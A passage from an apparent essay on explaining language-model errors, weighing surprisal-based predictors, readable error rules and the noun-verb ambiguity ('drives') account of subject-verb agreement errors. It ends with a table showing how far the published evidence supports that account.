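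Some of the highest scores are weaker evidence than they seem. On one task, the smallest Qwen model had an F1 of 98.3% with each of the three simple measures. A predictor that always predicted an error would get this score if the model failed on about 97% of the items. The identical scores suggest that all three measures predicted an error on nearly every item.

Mi and colleagues argue that models fail on such expressions because they misinterpret the input from the start. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it. A surprising expression may also be rare, or may occur in sentences that are difficult for other reasons. Similarly, high surprisal at "drives" might predict a wrong verb later even if the model had not taken "drives" for a noun. To test the cause, a researcher would have to change how the model reads the word and see whether the error disappeared.

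In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) offer something between a predictor and an explanation. Their program learns readable rules that describe a question-answering system's errors, and they used these rules to improve two systems modestly. A researcher can at least use a readable rule to decide what to change in a controlled test. But the feature in the rule may only accompany the cause. For example, the rule may mention an embedded clause when the ambiguous verb is causing the errors.

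A good predictor shows that the errors follow a pattern and provides a baseline for judging other explanations. If a predictor covers 80% of a model's agreement errors and the noun-verb explanation covers 12% at the same precision, most of the pattern has some other source. A researcher can also add the presence of ambiguous verbs as a feature to a predictor that already uses sentence length, embedded clauses and word frequency. If this improves predictions on new sentences, ambiguity carries information that the other features lack, which is a good reason to test whether it causes errors.

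### The checks applied to "drives"

Without a later study that tests the explanation directly, the table relies mainly on the original 2016 paper.

| Check | Published evidence for the "drives" explanation |
|---|---|
| Covers a stated share of errors | Unknown. Linzen and colleagues gave two examples from 200 errors, but no count. |
| Predicts errors on new sentences | Not tested. |
| Predicts successes | Not tested. The authors did not count ambiguous verbs in the sentences the network got right. |
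| Gives the particular wrong answer | Yes in both examples, but only two answers were possible, and the authors already knew which one the network had chosen. |
| Removing the cause removes the error | Not tested. Turk and Neu's results for ambiguous noun forms in GPT-2 make an effect plausible. |
| Holds in other training runs and models | Most of the 20 runs made the errors, but nobody tested their cause. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* tested noun-verb ambiguity in other models, but not its effect on agreement. |
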